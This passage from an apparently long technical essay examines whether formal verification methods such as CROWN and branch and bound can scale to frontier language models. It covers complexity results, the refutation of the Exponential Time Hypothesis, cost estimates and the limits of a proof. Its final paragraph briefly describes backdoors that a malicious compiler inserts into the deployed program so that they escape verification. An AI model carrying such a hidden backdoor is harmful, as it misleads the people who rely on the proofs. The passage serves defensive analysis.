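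A verifier can ignore an inactive expert only if it proves that the router never picks that expert for any input in the set, which is much like proving that a neuron is always off. Such a proof may be possible for a short prompt and a tiny input set, but the router sends different tokens of a long prompt to different experts, so the prompt may use most of the model. The number of parameters a verifier has to handle therefore lies between the active count and the total.

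The size of the largest verified network also depends on what counts as verified. The next table lists the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro divided by the size of each of six candidates.

| Verified network | Parameters | Gap, total | Gap, active |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, a special image architecture | up to 2 billion | 1,400 | 52 |
| VGGNet16, an ordinary image classifier | 138 million | 20,000 | 750 |
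| GPT-2 small, using sampled error allowances | 124 million | 23,000 | 840 |
| TinyBERT, with strict bounds | about 15 million | 190,000 | 6,900 |
| Vision transformers, 62% of hard queries settled | 76,000 | 37 million | 1.4 million |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 220 million | 8 million |

This is why published ratios differ by orders of magnitude. Dolcetti and colleagues' ranges imply a ratio from about 100,000 to a billion, because their smallest competition networks have a few hundred parameters. If the limit is taken as 10 million parameters, a model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger. Neither comparison uses VGGNet16.

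For language models, TinyBERT gives the fairest comparison, since its bounds are strict and it contains attention layers. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the TinyBERT proof covers small changes to a few word embeddings, while the properties people want from a frontier model are much broader.

The gap has grown, even by the measure most favourable to ordinary verifiers. When VGGNet16 entered the competition in 2022, Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters, about 3,900 times as many as VGGNet16. The ratio is now about 20,000.

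### Turning a logic problem into a network

The evidence that verification is hard in the worst case comes from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins up to three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes every clause true.

The SAT ReLU benchmark turns such formulas into verification queries. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, c + 2v hidden neurons and two outputs, y1 and y2. The following construction fits that description:

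1. Treat an input of 1 as true and 0 as false, so that the negation of x has the value 1 − x.
2. For each clause whose three terms have the values p, q and r, add the neuron ReLU(1 − p − q − r). It outputs 1 if all three terms are false and 0 if at least one is true.
3. Let y1 be 1 minus the sum of these neurons. At inputs of 0 and 1, y1 reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
4. For each input, add the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1), and let y2 be the sum of all the differences ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). Each difference is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

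The verifier then has to prove that no input gives both y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. Any counterexample is a solution to the formula, and a proof shows that the formula has none.

For the formula (A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C), the input (1, 0, 0) satisfies both clauses and gives y1 = 1 and y2 = 0, so it is a counterexample. The input (½, ½, 0) also gives y1 = 1, because two half-true terms add up to 1 in each clause, but it gives y2 = 1, so it is not a counterexample.

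Any complete verifier for ReLU networks can therefore solve 3-SAT. Every problem in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check) reduces to 3-SAT, so a verifier that always finished in polynomial time could solve all of them in polynomial time.

#### Small and noisy networks

Restricting the network's shape does not remove the difficulty. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard in this sense even with one hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for deep networks only four neurons wide. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that deep networks remain NP-hard to verify even when the number of inputs is small and fixed.

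*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that such artificial networks can stay hard to verify when a little random noise is added to their weights, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the weights lining up exactly. The paper uses a different encoding, in which each clause with terms p, q and r gets four neurons. Three are ReLU(p − ½) and its counterparts for q and r, each with an output weight of 2/3, and the fourth is ReLU((p + q + r)/3 − 1/3), with an output weight of −1. A true clause adds exactly 1/3 to the output whether one, two or three of its terms are true, and a false clause adds nothing.

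Soltanalian starts from formulas in which either every clause can be true at once or at most nine-tenths can. The corresponding networks' maximum outputs differ between the two cases by an amount proportional to the number of clauses, m. This gap is large enough that adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 to every weight changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on average over this noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for all of NP. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

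### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

NP-completeness alone does not imply that complete verification takes exponential time. It shows only that a polynomial-time verifier would prove P = NP, which is still an open question. Even if P and NP differ, an NP-complete problem might take 2^√n steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n. People often infer exponential time from NP-completeness anyway. Vorobyov and Ilyushin, for example, write that in practice it forces a complete verifier to use branch and bound with exponential worst-case time.

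Proving that verification takes exponential time requires a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. A formula can have far more clauses than variables, but a standard technique splits it into formulas with few clauses each, without adding much to the total time. The SAT ReLU construction then turns each of these into a network whose neuron count is proportional to n. If the hypothesis is true, verification therefore takes exponential time in the number of hidden neurons.

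In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so no constant c works. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, which an internal Claude model discovered and which comes with a computer-checked proof.

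The refutation removes the support for some results about verification. Froese and colleagues had relied on the hypothesis to conclude that the obvious method, listing every region in which the network is linear, is essentially the best possible. Their NP-hardness results did not assume the hypothesis.

#### An older hypothesis that survives

A slightly weaker assumption can replace the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves every formula of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict it.

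Brunner and colleagues also give a rule for transferring this limit to other problems. Applied to the SAT ReLU construction, the rule implies that no complete verifier can always finish within 2^(N^0.99) steps, where N is the number of hidden neurons. For a million neurons, that is about 2^871,000 steps. Worst-case verification time is therefore probably still close to exponential, but this conclusion depends on an unproved hypothesis much like the one that has just failed.

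### Why the new 3-SAT algorithms do not speed up verification

The SAT ReLU construction translates formulas into networks, but using a 3-SAT algorithm to verify a network requires translating the network into a formula, which makes the problem much larger. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that the new algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

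Even a modest increase in the number of variables can cancel the gain from a faster algorithm. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems that ask for a connected set of points in a graph. A natural translation of these problems uses about n·log n variables for n points. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor of roughly √(log n), so the translation's extra factor of log n outweighs the improvement.

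The growth is worse for neural networks because a formula has to represent the arithmetic bit by bit. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes about 1,000 single-bit operations, each needing at least one variable. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so its formula would have at least 13 million variables. Branch and bound on the original network has at most 300 neurons to split. If the hidden constant in OpenAI's bound were 1, the new algorithm would need about 2^12,000,000 steps on the formula, compared with a worst case of 2^300 for branch and bound.

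The algorithms are also impractical for 3-SAT itself. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's faster version tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026) found in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that, on formulas with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's algorithm beats the best existing methods only above about 2^33,858 clauses. His improvements lower this to about 2^420, still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He also proved that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can beat existing methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables.

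### Worst cases and trained networks

Worst-case results show that some networks are hard to verify, but a particular trained network may not be. Verifiers already do far better than the worst case. SAT ReLU formulas have up to 100 variables, which allow up to about 10^30 assignments, yet four verifiers settled all 100 queries in 2026 with a limit of about 100 seconds per query. Reluplex's 41 proofs of the first ACAS Xu property took an average of about 37,000 splits, or roughly 2^15, compared with a worst case of 2^300.

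The exponential running time comes only from splitting. Bound propagation takes polynomial time, and a network whose bounds are tight enough needs no splitting. The worst-case results show that no complete verifier can be fast on every network unless P = NP, but whether frontier models are among the hard cases depends on how loose their bounds are.

Prompt length creates a separate difficulty. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a verifier that can run the model but not inspect its internals may have to try every allowed input before it can prove a property. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts about a million tokens, which allows far too many prompts to try. The same problem would arise for a tiny model with the same context length. A verifier that can inspect the model's internals can avoid it by handling whole sets of inputs at once, provided the sets can be described compactly.

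### How much a speedup buys

If each additional split doubles the tree, a verifier that becomes 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more splits in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. The table converts some speedups from earlier experiments into additional splits in the same way.

| Improvement | Speedup | Extra splits |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level lookahead in α,β-CROWN | 1.1 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
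| Filtered Smart Branching instead of BaBSR | 1.5 to 7.3 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| Batched GPU bounds with tuned slopes instead of linear programs | 4.5 to 44 | 2.2 to 5.5 |
| β-CROWN instead of linear programs | 10 to 460 | 3.4 to 8.8 |
| GPUPoly instead of DeepPoly on a CPU | 920 to 68,000 | 9.8 to 16 |

Hardware growth adds little by this measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At that rate, a verifier with a constant share of the chips gains 1.3 splits a year.

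This arithmetic is too pessimistic for networks in which one split settles many other neurons. On the ACAS Xu property, about 15 doublings were enough for 300 neurons, or one doubling for every 20 neurons. If that ratio held for larger networks, a 1,000-fold speedup would allow about 200 more neurons instead of ten. Improving the ratio would help more than any constant speedup, because halving the doublings per neuron would double the number of neurons within reach. Tighter bounds, cutting planes and certified training all improve the ratio.

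#### If cost grows polynomially

Verifiers have a better chance of catching up when bounds are tight enough to avoid a large search. Suppose verification time grows as N^k, where N is now the number of parameters. The earlier formula for CROWN's running time gives k = 1.5 if the network gets wider and k = 2 if it gets deeper. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the largest network a verifier can handle grows by a factor of 2.5^(1/k) a year. The last two columns show what it would take for verifiers to go from VGGNet16 to 2.8 trillion parameters if models stopped growing today.

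| k | Yearly growth in verifiable size | Extra compute needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.84-fold | 3 million-fold | 16 |
| 2 | 1.58-fold | 400 million-fold | 22 |
| 3 | 1.36-fold | 8 trillion-fold | 32 |

But models are still growing. At the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, they would stay ahead of verifiers even if verification time grew only in proportion to model size. At the slower rate of 1.6-fold a year since GPT-3, a verifier with k = 2 would keep the gap about the same, and one with k = 1.5 would need about 70 years to close it.

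However, the competition uses far less compute than a large developer has available. The average limit for a VGGNet16 query was 20 minutes on a machine with at most one GPU, enough for about 4 × 10^16 operations. Meta reports using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, about a billion times as many. Using that much compute on one proof would increase the verifiable size about 30,000-fold if k = 2, more than the 20,000-fold gap, but only about 1,000-fold if k = 3. So if bounds stayed tight as networks grew, a large developer might already have enough compute for such a proof.

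The premise that gains will be modest is an unproven extrapolation from past research. AI systems may also change the pace of progress. Vibecheck shows that they can build a competitive verifier in two months, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that they can find algorithms that experts did not expect to exist. Neither result has yet led to a verifier that handles much larger networks.

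### One CROWN query on a large language model

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient test case because all its parameters are active and Meta has published its dimensions. It has 126 layers and represents each token with 16,384 numbers, and its feed-forward layers are 53,248 neurons wide. The estimate below is a rough calculation, not a published result:

1. In each layer, CROWN needs limits on about 158,000 quantities per token. These are two sets of 53,248 numbers in the feed-forward part, 18,432 queries, keys and values, and 32,768 inputs to normalisation. Over 126 layers, that makes about 20 million per token.
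2. Attention scores add more, because each of the 128 heads compares every token with all the tokens before it.
3. Bounding one quantity takes about as much work as running the model once on the whole prompt, or 810 billion operations per token.

The number of quantities and the work for each both grow with the prompt's length, so the total work grows at least with the square of that length.

| Tokens that can vary | Operations | Compared with training |
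|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 1/24,000 |
| 100 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1/220 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 0.6 |
| 128,000, the full context | 1.4 × 10^31 | 370,000 times as much |

Compute is therefore not the immediate obstacle for short prompts. At 100 trillion operations per second, the ten-token query would take about 4,500 GPU-hours, which a frontier developer could easily afford. A hundred gradient steps of α-CROWN might take 300 times as much work, which is still about 1% of the training compute.

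#### Memory

The weights alone take up 1.6 TB as 32-bit numbers, which requires 68 of the 24 GB GPUs used in the competition. A verifier can split the weights across GPUs and process the coefficient matrices in batches, so their size doesn't rule out a CROWN pass.

The slopes in α-CROWN are a bigger problem. If every quantity in the ten-token query had its own slope for each earlier feed-forward neuron, the slopes would fill about 27 petabytes, nearly 17,000 times the memory of the weights. Small transformers show a similar imbalance. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran branch and bound on a vision transformer with 0.3 MB of weights, memory use peaked at 1,020 MB for just 78 subproblems. The verifier could share slopes between quantities, or discard each set after using it, but this would probably loosen the bounds.

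#### Loose bounds

Bounds become too loose to certify much long before compute or memory runs out. Counted the same way, a ten-token CROWN query on GPT-2 small takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, or 20 seconds at the same speed. Yet in the attention tests, CROWN could certify almost nothing at that model's second layer. Llama has 126 layers, and the errors tend to compound from one layer to the next.

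Splitting could not make up for this. The ten-token query involves 67 million feed-forward neurons. If only one in a million needed a split, and each split doubled the number of subproblems, there would be 2^67 subproblems. Bounding the output once for each would take about 30 million times the compute used to train the model. Llama's activation function is also curved, so a single split would not remove a neuron's error the way it does with ReLU.

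Low precision is another difficulty. Moonshot AI distributes Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8-bit form, and the verifiers Murray tested could not certify anything even at 16 bits.

More hardware alone would therefore not solve the problem. A verifier for frontier models would need bounds that stay tight through a hundred or more attention layers, or developers would have to train the models to keep those bounds tight. Such training has worked for LipNeXt models with up to 2 billion parameters, but they leave out attention. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that limiting how much a language model can amplify a change in its input would also damage its abilities, because attention could no longer focus sharply on one token.

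### Whether a proof has to cover the whole model

The claim being proved determines how much of a model the proof has to cover. A small verified controller may be enough to keep a robot within a marked area. To guarantee that no prompt makes a chatbot reveal a password stored in its weights, developers would have to prove something about the whole model or about a filter on all its output.

A verifier can prove a property of a whole model without processing the whole model at once. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest decomposing a model into independent parts and verifying them in parallel. But the layers of a transformer are not independent, and the layer-by-layer proofs for GPT-2 cannot yet be combined into a proof for the whole model. If they could, the number of proofs would grow only in proportion to depth, although each would still have to cover the full width of the layer and length of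 the prompt.

*BEAVER* keeps the input fixed and examines the answers the model might give. A language model usually chooses each token at random, using probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can lead to many answers. The verifier checks every answer whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance ε. The probabilities of all complete answers add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/ε answers can exceed the tolerance. With ε = 0.001, that is at most 1,000 answers, however many parameters the model has.

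The experiments covered privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language in five models. These models are far larger than bound propagation can handle, but the result for one prompt does not apply to a reworded version. Many answers that are each unlikely can also add up to a substantial risk.

Verifiers would also have to keep up with updates. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after K3, with further training and with sparse attention replacing full attention in some layers, so a proof about K3 would not have carried over. Dolcetti and colleagues note that a model needs verifying only once if it stays the same. For models that change often, they mention incremental verification, which reuses parts of an earlier proof, as a possible answer. It would help most when an update leaves most of the bounds nearly the same.

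Even a proof about the whole model would not rule out some attacks. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes attacks in which a malicious compiler adds a backdoor while converting a network into the program that runs it. The backdoor is then present only in the deployed program, which the proof does not cover. Ruling this out would require a proof about the compiler or the finished program.
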